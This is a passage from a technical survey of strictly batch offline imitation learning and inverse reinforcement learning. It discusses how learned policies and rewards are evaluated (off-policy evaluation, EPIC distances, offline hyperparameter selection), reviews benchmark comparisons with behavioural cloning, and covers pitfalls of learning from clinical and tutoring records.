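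They also bound how much a given held-out error can cost. Let ε be the error rate in the expert's states, H the number of steps and u the most that a single deviation can cost in the long run. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most the smaller of

H C u ε and H² ε

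With 95% agreement over 100 steps, the bound is 1 if C = 2 and u = 0.1, but rises to 100, the most any policy could lose, if C = 20 and u = 1. ε can be estimated from the held-out records, but C depends on where the learner would go and u on what would happen after a mistake.

Spencer and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks report how often the learner disagrees with the expert in states that the *learner* reaches. This would catch the braking policy, but it requires rollouts and an expert who can be questioned about unfamiliar states. It still counts harmless disagreements.

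### Off-policy evaluation and patient outcomes

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return a policy would earn in a live test. It needs a reward for every recorded step, but strictly batch records don't include rewards, so the analyst has to supply one, such as patient survival or the learned reward itself.

It also needs records that cover what the policy would do. In the earlier reweighting example, one patient had a weight of 59,049. A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If the other 999 patients in the archive each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 1.03, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient. Methods that fit action values instead of reweighting avoid extreme weights, but they have to extrapolate wherever the policy chooses an action missing from the records. Both approaches also assume that the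 charts contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Evaluating a policy with the learned reward is circular, because a policy trained to do well under that reward should score well whether or not the reward matches the demonstrator's. Hussenot and colleagues tried selecting policies by their return under the learned reward, which they measured with live rollouts. This usually worked worse than selecting them by action error. One reason they give is that adversarial methods keep changing the reward during training, so scores from different runs may not be comparable.

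The reward log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the clinicians' policy, avoids some of this because it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the same dynamics. If the analyst also counts the entropy bonus, a policy's score under this reward is

−Σ_t β^t E[KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_E(·|s_t))]

where the average is over the states that the policy being scored would reach. No policy can score above zero, which is what the clinicians' own policy scores. Off-policy evaluation with this reward therefore measures how far a policy departs from the clinicians in its own states, much like the mismatch that Spencer and colleagues recommend, and can't show that it would do better than they do.

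A seemingly more independent check, **agreement with outcomes**, compares patients who received the treatment the policy recommended with patients who didn't. This comparison measures an association, so treating better outcomes in the first group as evidence for the policy assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike.

Suppose an archive contains 800 mild cases with 5% mortality and 200 severe cases with 40% mortality, and that treatment makes no difference to either. The policy agrees with clinicians on 90% of the mild cases and half of the severe ones, which are harder to predict. Mortality is then 9% where they agree (76 of 820) and 24% where they disagree (44 of 180). The policy appears to save lives only because it agrees with clinicians more often about patients who were likely to survive anyway. The analyst can correct for severity if the chart records it, but not for something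 a clinician noticed and never wrote down.

### Why a reward is harder to score than a policy

Held-out likelihood can test the policy that a reward implies, but it gives every reward in the shaping family the same score.

**Expert review** is an alternative in which the analyst shows the learned reward to clinicians and asks whether it reflects what they care about. This estimates whether the reward looks plausible, and it assumes that clinicians can recognise their own reward. They might reject a shaped reward because it appears to penalise recovery, even though it can lead to exactly the right decisions. In the 80/20 example, the clinicians disliked treatment a but chose it for its effect on the next day's state. A reviewer who knows that a is standard practice might approve a reward that wrongly makes a attractive in itself.

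Reviewers could more safely compare the total rewards of complete patient stays that began in the same state. Shaping adds the same amount to each of these totals, so it can't change their order. The reviewers' own biases would remain, and Hussenot and colleagues warn that selecting policies by biased human judgment can produce biased policies.

In a simulator, researchers often train a new policy on the learned reward and measure the policy's return under the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that this test can give a correct reward a bad score if training fails to optimise it, and a wrong reward a good score if its mistakes don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The policy goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes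 unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst outcome for the user.

### Distances between rewards

Gleave and colleagues instead compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other would count harmless shaping as error, so their measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first puts both rewards into a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[βR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − βR(S,A,S′)]

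Here R(s,a,s′) is a reward that can depend on the next state. The capital letters denote states and actions drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. If R contains a shaping term Φ(s) − βΦ(s′), the averages contain matching terms that cancel it.

The earlier shaping example used Φ = 10 for normal blood oxygen, Φ = 0 for low blood oxygen and β = 0.9. Suppose a patient earns a reward of 1 for each transition that ends with normal oxygen. Actions don't affect the rewards in this example, and the averages weight both states equally.

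| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to normal | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Normal to low | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Low to normal | 1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| Low to low | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average shaped reward is 6 starting from normal, −4 starting from low and 1 overall. For the third transition, the shaped reward's standard form is therefore −8 + 0.9 × 6 + 4 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5.

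EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. In the table, the unprocessed rewards have a correlation of −0.62 and a distance of 0.90, but their standard forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

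The choice of transitions matters because the formula pairs states without regard to the dynamics, so some transitions may be physically impossible, and a learned reward may assign them arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this criticism and proposes DARD, a distance that takes the dynamics into account. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), DARD uses more realistic transitions but is still highly sensitive to ones missing from the sample. *STARC* (2023) develops a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in performance, but some of the best-performing versions require value functions, which take much more computation.

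EPIC's own guarantee also depends on coverage. If D is the distance between the true reward R and the learned reward, the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − β)

in true return, where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of R. K is the largest ratio between how often the policies that are best for either reward make a transition and how often it appears in the chosen distribution. With 50 states, two actions and uniform coverage, K could be as high as 5,000. For β = 0.9, a typical reward size of 1 and a distance of only 0.01, the bound is then 8,000. If every reward is either 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 20, so this bound is useless. With K = 1, it would be 1.6. The bound does apply to new dynamics, as long as the chosen distribution covers the transitions that occur there.

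EPIC ignores the scale of a reward. Scale doesn't affect the choices of a demonstrator who always takes the best action, but it does affect those of a soft-optimal one. For example, doubling a difference of 1 between two action values raises the probability of the better action from 73% to 88%. Two rewards with an EPIC distance of zero can therefore lead to different predicted choices.

The result also depends on whether the researcher computes the learned reward for each transition or averages it over next states. Methods like IQ-Learn compute Q(s,a) − βV(s′) for each transition. Changing the levels of the scores is then pure shaping, so EPIC treats all the resulting rewards as identical. They are generally no longer identical if the researcher first averages over the recorded next states to get r(s,a). In the 80/20 example, two averaged rewards gave different predictions for the share of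 clinicians who would choose a after a change in the dynamics, 40% and 80%. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of such a change should therefore compare the averaged rewards.

All of these distances require a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different techniques and placing more trust in large clusters of similar ones. This helps if the techniques make different assumptions. But two methods can also agree because they share a bias, as when the penalties in RCAL and IQ-Learn both gave the wrong sign to the clinicians' immediate reward for *a*.

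### Choosing settings without live returns

Every method has *hyperparameters*, which are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the size of the network or the weight on a penalty. Many researchers train policies with different hyperparameters, run them in the simulator and keep the best. This breaks the no-simulator rule even if the training algorithm never uses the simulator.

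Choosing settings by live testing can give a large advantage. Suppose 25 combinations of settings lead to policies whose true normalised returns are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A researcher who chooses the best policy by live testing will report about 90 on average. Someone with only the archive and no useful way to rank the policies would expect 70.

Hussenot and colleagues measured this effect with more than 10,000 trained agents across nine environments. For each of three algorithms, they repeatedly drew 25 of 100 combinations of settings and picked the best one according to each of several measures. On a group of simulated hand-manipulation tasks, choosing by true return instead of any of the substitutes made all three algorithms look much better. Some of the chosen policies outperformed the expert they were imitating, which Hussenot and colleagues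 regard as an artefact of the selection.

The best substitute was the distance between the states visited by the learner and by the expert, but measuring it requires rollouts. Action error, the only substitute that worked entirely offline, generally did worse, although it still led to at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of algorithm and task. Another option is to reuse settings that worked on a similar task with a known reward, which needs no live testing on the new task.

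Some recent work still uses information that demonstrations alone don't provide. *SynIL* (2026), an offline imitation method for imperfect demonstrations, tunes one setting by hand to maximize correlation with the true reward. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies for holding buses at stops. It first tunes them by simulated performance, then tests an offline alternative that ranks policies by their average estimated action value. That estimate relies on a reward, and it can be too high for the same reason that planning in a learned model overestimates the chosen plan.

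**A protocol that uses only data.** Smith and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure in 2023.

1. Split the data into three parts: one to train policies, one to train an evaluator and one to check the evaluator.
2. Tune the evaluator on at least two deterministic policies whose quality is already known. Its estimates should converge to their known values and clearly separate the better policy from the worse.
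3. Train each imitation method with several settings and random seeds.
4. Evaluate every resulting policy and average its estimated value over held-out starting states.
5. Select the policy with the highest estimate, and only then run it in the real environment to obtain the score for publication.

Smith and colleagues evaluate policies with Expected SARSA, which fits action values to the target r + β Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) for the policy π under evaluation. Checking this evaluator on known policies matters because off-policy evaluation has its own hyperparameters, including the mix of training data. They acknowledge that it may still fail to converge for some learned policies.

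The protocol prevents the simulator from influencing the selection, but it needs recorded rewards, exploratory data and policies of known quality, none of which a strictly batch learner has. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests hyperparameter settings for an agent that will later learn online, using a learned model that must predict rewards as well as next states.

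**RACE** comes closer to the strict setting because it needs only held-out demonstrations that ended in success. Kim and colleagues designed it to rank *checkpoints*, versions of a robot policy saved during training. For each recorded state, it finds similar states in the demonstrations and sets a threshold based on how much the demonstrated actions vary there. A predicted action within the threshold scores 1. Larger deviations score less, falling to 0.37 at twice the threshold if there is only one group of actions to compare.

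RACE then multiplies the scores along each demonstration and averages the running product. Suppose a policy makes one such deviation in four steps. If the deviation comes first, the running product is 0.37 at every step, so the average is also 0.37. If it comes last, the average is 0.84. An ordinary average of the scores would be 0.84 in both cases, even though an early deviation makes the rest of the demonstration a poor guide to the states the policy would reach.

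RACE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with live success on eight simulated tasks, compared with 0.52 for the cloning loss and −0.22 for mean squared action error, although the intervals around the last two were wide. On four of the tasks, replacing the running product with an ordinary average reduced RACE's correlation from 0.76 to 0.63. On real robots, the cloning loss and action error ranked policies of one type backwards but were moderately informative about those of another.

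Variation among demonstrations is only a proxy for how much deviation a task can tolerate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error, and that the score ranks policies without estimating their success rates. Using the same RACE settings for every task lowered its average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69, and a strictly batch learner has no live success rates to tune them with.

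None of these procedures can select the settings that determine a reward's levels. Held-out likelihood can detect a penalty heavy enough to distort the policy, but it can't distinguish between penalties that fit the records equally well, as the squared and absolute penalties did in the 80/20 example.

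## What comparison experiments have found

Researchers still disagree about whether any strictly batch method imitates a demonstrator better than behavioural cloning does, and whether the rewards these methods infer are accurate enough to use when conditions change. They have tested the first question far more often, because a simulator makes it easy to score a policy. Returns in this section are normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100, unless described as raw.

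### Whether anything beats cloning with demonstrations alone

Most later comparisons copy the tests of EDM that Jarrett and colleagues published in 2020. They compared EDM with behavioural cloning, RCAL, the deep successor feature network (DSFN), and the offline version of ValueDICE. They repeated the tests 50 times, using ten sets of demonstrations and five network initialisations for each set.

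| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | RCAL | DSFN | ValueDICE | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 32 | 23 | 32 | 32 | 43 |
| CartPole | 3 | 61 | 59 | 37 | 74 | 90 |
| CartPole | 15 | 100 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 1 | 80 | 42 | 6 | 86 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 98 | 83 | 23 | 95 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 15 | 99 | 100 | 83 | 98 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1 | 58 | 54 | 23 | 26 | 63 |
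| LunarLander | 3 | 87 | 88 | 70 | 39 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 15 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 42 | 97 |
| BeamRider | 1 | 12 | 30 | 0 | 18 | 49 |
| BeamRider | 3 | 15 | 46 | 1 | 33 | 79 |
| BeamRider | 15 | 40 | 72 | 8 | 51 | 99 |

EDM comes first or ties for first in every row, but its lead over behavioral cloning is clearly larger than the sampling error only on CartPole. With three demonstrations on CartPole, the raw returns were about 452 for EDM and 311 for cloning, out of a possible 500. If the two averages are independent, they differ by about five standard errors. With one demonstration on Acrobot or LunarLander, the difference is no more than one standard error. Confirming a six-point lead on LunarLander would take roughly 700 repeats instead of 50.

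The gaps are largest on BeamRider, between 36 and 64 points, but returns there vary so much that none reaches two standard errors. Jarrett and colleagues also tried 7 and 10 demonstrations, and all five gaps favour EDM, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On the other three tasks, 15 demonstrations are enough for cloning to catch up.

Jarrett and colleagues took most of EDM's settings from published code for energy-based models and reported that these worked well with a step size of 0.01. For the other methods, they used the best settings from the original code where they could. Cloning was EDM without the occupancy loss, trained for a fixed 10,000 steps. They mention no weight decay or early stopping to keep it from overfitting, so the occupancy loss may have helped because it was the only regulariser in the comparison. Swamy and colleagues criticised EDM's objective with counterexamples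 but ran no experiments, so their critique challenges only the explanation for these scores.

### The re-examination of ValueDICE

Tests of ValueDICE raised a similar question about overfitting. In the original experiments on simulated robots, Kostrikov and colleagues found that cloning usually couldn't recover the expert's behaviour from one demonstration, although it could from ten, while ValueDICE did well with one. Most of those runs let ValueDICE act in the environment, but an offline version also beat cloning on many tasks.

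In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how ValueDice could outperform behavioral cloning offline when, in the worst case, no offline method can improve much on cloning. They reran the offline comparison with one complete demonstration and five random seeds, changing one component at a time.

- Cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is typical of overfitting. A small amount of weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's weights, brought it level with ValueDICE and close to the expert.
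- The published ValueDICE code already contained a regulariser of its own, called orthogonal regularisation. Without it, ValueDICE performed poorly.
- Setting the discount to zero removes the next state from ValueDICE's objective. This version could still outperform cloning without weight decay, so the advantage can't have depended on matching occupancies.
- The cloning network in the original comparison predicted both an average action and its variance from the same hidden layers. Li and colleagues found that this worked very badly, and had their own network predict only the action, trained on squared error.

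Li and colleagues also proved two results for problems with finitely many states. With a discount of zero, the cloned policy is one of the best solutions to ValueDICE's objective. It is the only best solution if the distance between occupancies is instead measured as the sum of absolute differences, there is a single demonstration, episodes have a fixed length, and every candidate policy acts at random in states missing from the records. Neither proof covers ValueDICE at its usual discount of 0.99. For that case, they rely on the observation that training ValueDICE also reduces the cloning loss.

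They attribute cloning's success to how easy these benchmarks are. The current state and action almost completely determine a simulated robot's next state, and every episode starts from nearly the same position. If there were exactly one starting state and no randomness, a policy that copied one complete demonstration would repeat it perfectly and never reach an unfamiliar state. With ten equally likely starting states, one demonstration would leave a 90% chance of starting somewhere unfamiliar, and ten demonstrations would leave a 35% chance. For deterministic problems of this kind, the bound on cloning's shortfall is of order SH/N instead of Rajaraman and colleagues' SH²/N.

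The experiments support the explanation based on easy benchmarks much better than another claim in the same paper, that cloning is probably optimal on these robots because they resemble the worst-case problems behind the lower bound. They resemble those problems in that one wrong action can cause a fall from which the robot never recovers. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a robot that seldom leaves the demonstrated path is a poor example of a worst case.

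The argument also depends on complete recordings. A policy cloned from every 20th step of a 1,000-step run is trained on only 50 states. Li and colleagues found that ValueDICE failed on ten demonstrations thinned this way, even when it could interact with the environment. DAC, an adversarial method that also interacts with the environment, still worked. Earlier papers had often thinned their demonstrations, which partly explains cloning's poor reputation.

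Li and colleagues found evidence against the claim that ValueDICE's more elaborate objective was responsible for its offline results, but they say they don't consider ValueDICE weaker than behavioral cloning.

### IQ-Learn and later comparisons

In 2021, Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using the same design as Jarrett and colleagues but with ten repeats. They kept only every 20th step of the demonstrations on CartPole and Acrobot, and every fifth on LunarLander. With a single demonstration thinned this way, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. They report that it strongly outperformed EDM, AVRIL, ValueDICE and behavioral cloning on all three tasks.

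The tuning may have favoured IQ-Learn. Garg and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best and found that the best entropy weight was 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the environment. They ran EDM, AVRIL and ValueDICE from public code and describe no similar search for them. If they judged the settings by returns from running the policy in the environment, some of IQ-Learn's lead comes from information that a strictly offline learner doesn't have.

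Offline, IQ-Learn is cloning with a squared penalty on the implied rewards. The next states in that penalty may help, or any regulariser might work as well. Setting the discount to zero removes the next states and leaves a penalty on the action values. When Garg and colleagues tried this on CartPole with one demonstration, training became unstable and returns fell sharply, whereas returns stayed high with a discount of 0.99. Because both versions are regularised, this is better evidence for using next states than a comparison with unregularised cloning. But the test covers only one task with one demonstration, and a penalty weight that suits one discount may not suit the other. RCAL's penalty also uses next states, and with one demonstration RCAL scored below cloning on three of the four tasks in the table above.

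**Cloning's results as a baseline also vary between papers.** In a separate test on simulated robots, Garg and colleagues gave cloning ten complete demonstrations. It earned a raw return of 1,345 on the one-legged Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,533, and 2,272 on Ant, compared with the expert's 4,700. Kostrikov and colleagues had found ten demonstrations enough for cloning to match the expert's performance, and Li and colleagues needed only one. The recordings and code differed, so all of these results may be correct. A claim that a method "outperforms cloning" means little unless the reader knows how well the researchers implemented cloning.

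Agrawal and colleagues took this into account in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024). For the robots, they used squared-error cloning with orthogonal regularisation. With one demonstration and five seeds, cloning and SoftDICE were strong baselines, but cloning got worse on Ant and Walker2d as training continued. The Markov balance method stayed close to the expert on every task. Part of its advantage is therefore that an analyst who can't watch live returns doesn't need to know when to stop training. An analyst could also stop cloning when its loss on held-out demonstrations starts to rise, but a single demonstration leaves little data to hold out.

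Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with others on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using 1 to 15 demonstrations, 300 live episodes and ten repeats. Their method performed nearly as well as the expert with at most three demonstrations, and with only one on CartPole. IQ-Learn was the nearest competitor. The researchers also say that all the methods perform about as well as the expert when given enough demonstrations.

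No single experiment compares all of these methods. EDM and AVRIL can't handle continuous actions, so they are missing from the robot tests. Agrawal and colleagues also left out IQ-Learn because earlier work had found that its action values grow without limit on these robots when it learns from demonstrations alone. Conversely, Jarrett and colleagues had to change ValueDICE's output layer to make it choose from a fixed list of actions, which may be why it scored only 42 on LunarLander with 15 demonstrations.

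*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) introduces SPOIL, a method that alternates between updating action values and updating a policy. The paper's experiments used Garg and colleagues' expert recordings, thinned at the same rates, and ten random seeds. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn, and better than behavioral cloning and an earlier method, P²IL.

The reported score is for the best policy each algorithm found, so it relies on live returns and is probably too optimistic. This may also make the comparison fairer to cloning, since a policy that peaks early and then overfits is scored at its peak. Cloning still scored lower, so overfitting late in training probably doesn't explain the whole gap on these tasks. Thinning the demonstrations might explain it, because thinning removes the consecutive states that a cloned policy needs to follow a demonstration.

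The results suggest that several methods outperform plain cloning on small tasks with a few possible actions when given one to three demonstrations, or thinned ones. On the simulated robots, well-regularised cloning removes most of this advantage. CLARE's lead over cloning there, when trained on expert records alone, may also be partly due to the cloning term in its training.

### Comparisons that used more than demonstrations

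Some results that seem to bear on the same question come from learners that had additional information. Jarrett and colleagues gave EDM one CartPole demonstration plus further recorded states without their actions. Performance rose as the number of extra states grew to seven times the original amount. The gain was about as large as EDM's original lead over ValueDICE, but smaller than the gain from two more complete demonstrations. Plain cloning can't use states without actions, so EDM has an advantage when such records exist. The result also fits the interpretation that EDM learns better features by modelling which states occur.

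Garg and colleagues' highest robot scores also came from training that allowed interaction with the environment. With one demonstration, IQ-Learn earned a raw return of 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with the expert's 5,313.

Garg and colleagues also built a small problem to show why cloning fails. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the only demonstration never enters one state that the learner reaches half the time. An action available there leads back to the demonstrated path, but cloning has no example of it. Cloning scored an average of 54, while IQ-Learn scored 100. The researchers attribute this difference to IQ-Learn taking the dynamics into account. However, they ran the interactive version, which could visit the missing state and collect data on where each action led. With the demonstration alone, IQ-Learn would have no transition from that state either, so the example shows the value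 of interaction more than that of the method.

### What would settle the first question

In these simulated tasks, the demonstrators are trained agents, and a large enough network can represent their fixed policies exactly. Human demonstrators may act on information missing from the record, change their approach over time and disagree with each other. It isn't clear which methods would perform worse as a result. Cloning would lose the guarantees that depend on representing the expert, but methods that also assume soft-optimal choice or accurate transition estimates have more assumptions that could fail.

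A decisive experiment would use complete recordings of demonstrations, on tasks with the random transitions and widely varying starting states that Li and colleagues recommend. Researchers would try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method, including behavioral cloning with weight decay and early stopping. They would choose among the settings using only held-out demonstrations, and commit to one policy per method before running any policy live.

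Researchers should also repeat the comparison after shuffling the recorded next states between records. Cloning ignores next states, so its results wouldn't change. If IQ-Learn or the Markov balance method kept its lead after the shuffle, the lead would have to come from ordinary regularisation. If the lead disappeared, the original next states must have contributed to it.

### Whether a recovered reward is accurate

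The most quoted evidence on rewards is the correlations Garg and colleagues calculated between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true ones: 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. They trained the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Pong versions with access to the environment, so those three figures are not from the strictly offline setting, and they do not label the CartPole and LunarLander figures as offline results. Calculating the rewards also requires a next state for each action, which they sampled from the environment.

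These correlations are easier to achieve than they look. The Hopper figure compares the total rewards of whole episodes. In a discounted total, shaping adds only a term that depends on the starting state, and Hopper always starts from nearly the same position. A heavily shaped reward could therefore have a correlation close to 1. If the totals were undiscounted, shaping would still have some effect, but much less than in a step-by-step comparison.

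On CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. A constant can't correlate with anything, so the figure of 0.99 must also refer to episode totals, and the true total is the length of the episode. Any learned reward that is positive and roughly constant would score highly on this measure. On Hopper, the same measure gave 0.72 for SQIL, an imitation method that doesn't infer the reward but trains on a fixed reward of 1 for demonstrated behaviour and 0 for everything else.

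Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid. The two methods recovered very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times as fast. This is good evidence that IQ-Learn can replace the slower method, but it doesn't show that either reward is correct.

Offline methods have done less well in tests that compare rewards state by state, such as Wei and colleagues' grid and Bajgar and colleagues' check of AVRIL's intervals.

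**The simulated bus-engine task** measures reward error most directly. Kang and colleagues generated replacement decisions from running and replacement costs they had set, so they could compare GLADIUS's estimates with the true costs. In some versions, they added irrelevant variables to each record to test whether GLADIUS could ignore them. The task is a good test of estimation because it can reveal sampling error, double-sampling bias or a network that is too small. But GLADIUS needs the reward of an anchor action as an input, and in a simulation the researchers can supply the correct value. A low error therefore shows that the method works when its main assumption is true, but not how often that assumption holds for real decisions.

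Reward error can also be large when the mistake is harmless, such as an anchor error that is the same in every state. If an analyst assumed a replacement cost of 4 instead of 5, the estimated cost of running a bus at mileage 1 would be 0 instead of 1, an error of 100%, but the predicted decisions would all be correct. An anchor error that varied with mileage could be smaller on average and still make the predicted decisions less accurate.

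### Whether it is useful when conditions change

Garg and colleagues tested learning from demonstrations alone under changed conditions in two experiments. In one, the demonstrations showed a lander that started near the top centre of the screen, but the learner had to start near the top left. The offline version of IQ-Learn couldn't adapt, and the lander usually flew off the screen. The interactive version learned to move sideways to the centre before landing as the expert did, and reached a raw return of 250 from ten demonstrations.

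In the second, a simulated arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes. The expert's raw return was about 990.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn, demonstrations only | IQ-Learn, with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |

The offline version of IQ-Learn reached a return of 325 with 20 demonstrations, while behavioral cloning needed 50. That return is still only a third of the expert's. Garg and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from one demonstration overfits to one target position.

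Both tests evaluated the policy that IQ-Learn had trained alongside its reward. The lander's physics and the goal of landing had not changed, so a planner with an accurate reward and a simulator could have worked out how to land from the new position. To test the reward itself, researchers would have to extract it, train a new policy on it under the changed conditions, and measure that policy's performance.

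**Transfer tests with supplementary data.** Zeng and colleagues trained new policies on an extracted reward, but the dynamics stayed the same, so a shaped reward could also have passed their test. They could have included a useful control by labeling the same transitions with log π(a|s) from a cloned policy. A method's reward should outperform this baseline before anyone credits the method with recovering the expert's goals. Yue and colleagues' test of CLARE's reward has the same limitation.

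*BiCQL-ML*, from November 2025, also uses transitions from outside the demonstrations. It reports consistently outperforming cloning, DAC and ValueDICE on simulated robots and D4RL datasets, in both reward alignment and robustness. The result is hard to interpret as evidence about rewards, because neither cloning nor ValueDICE infers a reward. The named baselines don't include CLARE, IQ-Learn or Zeng and colleagues' method, which were all available and do produce rewards. Because the method used extra transitions, the result also doesn't show that it would beat cloning with demonstrations alone.

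The use of trained demonstrators matters even more here than in the comparisons with cloning. Researchers usually train them on the benchmark's own reward, so a true reward exists, has a known form and produced the behaviour. A method that succeeds in these conditions can still learn a misleading reward from people who follow habits or rules, or whose goals change from day to day.

These comparisons lack an experiment that changes the dynamics but keeps the reward fixed. Researchers would record soft-optimal choices in one environment and have each method infer a reward from those records alone. They would then compute the choices each reward predicts in a second environment, using its true dynamics so that planning errors don't affect the comparison. Finally, they would compare these predictions with what the same demonstrators do there. The baselines should include log π from the first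 environment and the same method with different anchors or penalties.

Such a test needn't be large. In the 80/20 example, four rewards fit the original records perfectly but predicted that different shares of clinicians would choose treatment a under the new dynamics: 40%, 50%, 68% and 80%. Observing 200 independent choices in the second environment would be enough to tell these predictions apart, because the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Running the test with simulated agents would measure how well each method recovers a reward that is known to exist. Repeating it with people, under dynamics that the researchers vary at random, would also test whether one stable reward explains their choices in both environments.

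## What recordings of human behaviour add and have shown

Most of the experiments so far used trained agents in simulators that researchers could run as often as they liked. Data on human behaviour are usually records of what people have already done. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee and colleagues name healthcare, finance, education and industrial engineering as fields where logs of expert behaviour are fairly plentiful but new data are costly and risky to collect. A simulator is also hard to build. Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state of intensive-care patients with sepsis, but its errors accumulated, so it wasn't accurate enough to simulate whole stays. Jarrett and colleagues add that a policy's actions often affect people, so a learner that experiments puts them at risk.

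This makes the batch setting the usual one for learning from people, though there are exceptions. Engineers can simulate a car's brakes and steering accurately, so a learner studying drivers doesn't need to estimate those from records, but it still has to predict how other drivers would have reacted if the recorded driver had braked earlier. A simulator can include artificial drivers, but someone must specify their behaviour or estimate it from data, and any mistakes in it will carry over into the inferred reward. An online shop can test the effects of untried prices on randomly chosen customers at little risk to anyone.

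Tutoring software is also fairly easy to experiment with. Islam's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, describes a common practice in which the software first makes random but reasonable teaching decisions to generate exploratory data. The main obstacle is a shortage of students. Many studies have had fewer than 3,000 recorded sessions, and the resulting policies can still be ineffective.

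Medicine has simulators too. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that other researchers built from MIMIC intensive-care records by sorting patients and treatments into discrete categories. Such a simulator is a learned model of the dynamics, with the same lack of data on treatments that the original doctors never tried.

Benac and colleagues also question whether the reward is the right thing to infer. They argue that experts treating low blood pressure can say which outcomes are good, but find it much harder to specify how the body responds to treatment. In robotics, they say, the reward can be difficult to write down. Lee and colleagues argue, to the contrary, that medical experts may forget to include part of what they care about, such as comfort for patients they can't save, or may pursue something without realising it. Both arguments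 can be right, since clinicians can easily say that survival is good but would find it much harder to say how many days on a ventilator a small improvement in survival is worth.

Archives of human behaviour often include outcomes, such as patient deaths or exam marks, alongside the demonstrations. A learner that uses these outcomes to decide which demonstrations to copy is still offline, but it has information that a strictly batch learner lacks. This matters for several of the results below.

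### Four complications

Medical records can omit information that clinicians act on, such as a patient's visible exhaustion. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain chart are exhausted, and clinicians ventilate 95% of these and 10% of the others. Ventilation raises an exhausted patient's chance of survival from 30% to 60%, while the others have a 95% chance with or without it. In the records, 67% of ventilated patients survive, compared with 93% of the rest, because most of the ventilated patients were exhausted. A learner that treats these figures as the effect of ventilation will conclude that it lowers survival. To explain why clinicians use it anyway, the learner has to infer that they value ventilation for its own sake or care little about survival. More records with the same omission would make the learner more confident in these mistaken conclusions.

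**Different or changing aims.** Islam gives the example of students who use the same tutoring software, where some want to learn as much as possible and others want to finish quickly. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the first chooses to solve a problem independently 90% of the time and the second 10%. The pooled records show a 50/50 split. Under a soft-optimal model, this implies that students are indifferent, although none of them are. The sequence of choices gives a clue to the difference, because a student who solved the last problem independently will do so again 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Aims can also change within a session. A student may begin by asking for help and later want to work alone, and a clinician's priorities may change as a patient gets worse.

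**Imperfect skill.** Soft-optimal choice models allow for mistakes but assume that people make fewer of them when more is at stake. Suppose clinicians choose the better of two treatments 95% of the time for a common illness and 55% of the time for a rare one that they don't understand well. The inferred differences in action value are 2.94 and 0.20. These values imply that the choice matters about 15 times as much for the common illness, even though the clinicians may care equally about both groups of patients.

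Benac and colleagues use a different model of choice, partly because clinicians often pick from a group of similar drugs without ranking them. They assume that every action the expert took is within some margin ε of the best, and that every other action is worse than those by at least ε. Under this assumption, an 80/20 split between two treatments means only that they are close in value. This avoids reading too much into frequencies, but it makes the method more sensitive to single mistakes, because a treatment that someone chose once in error counts as nearly optimal.

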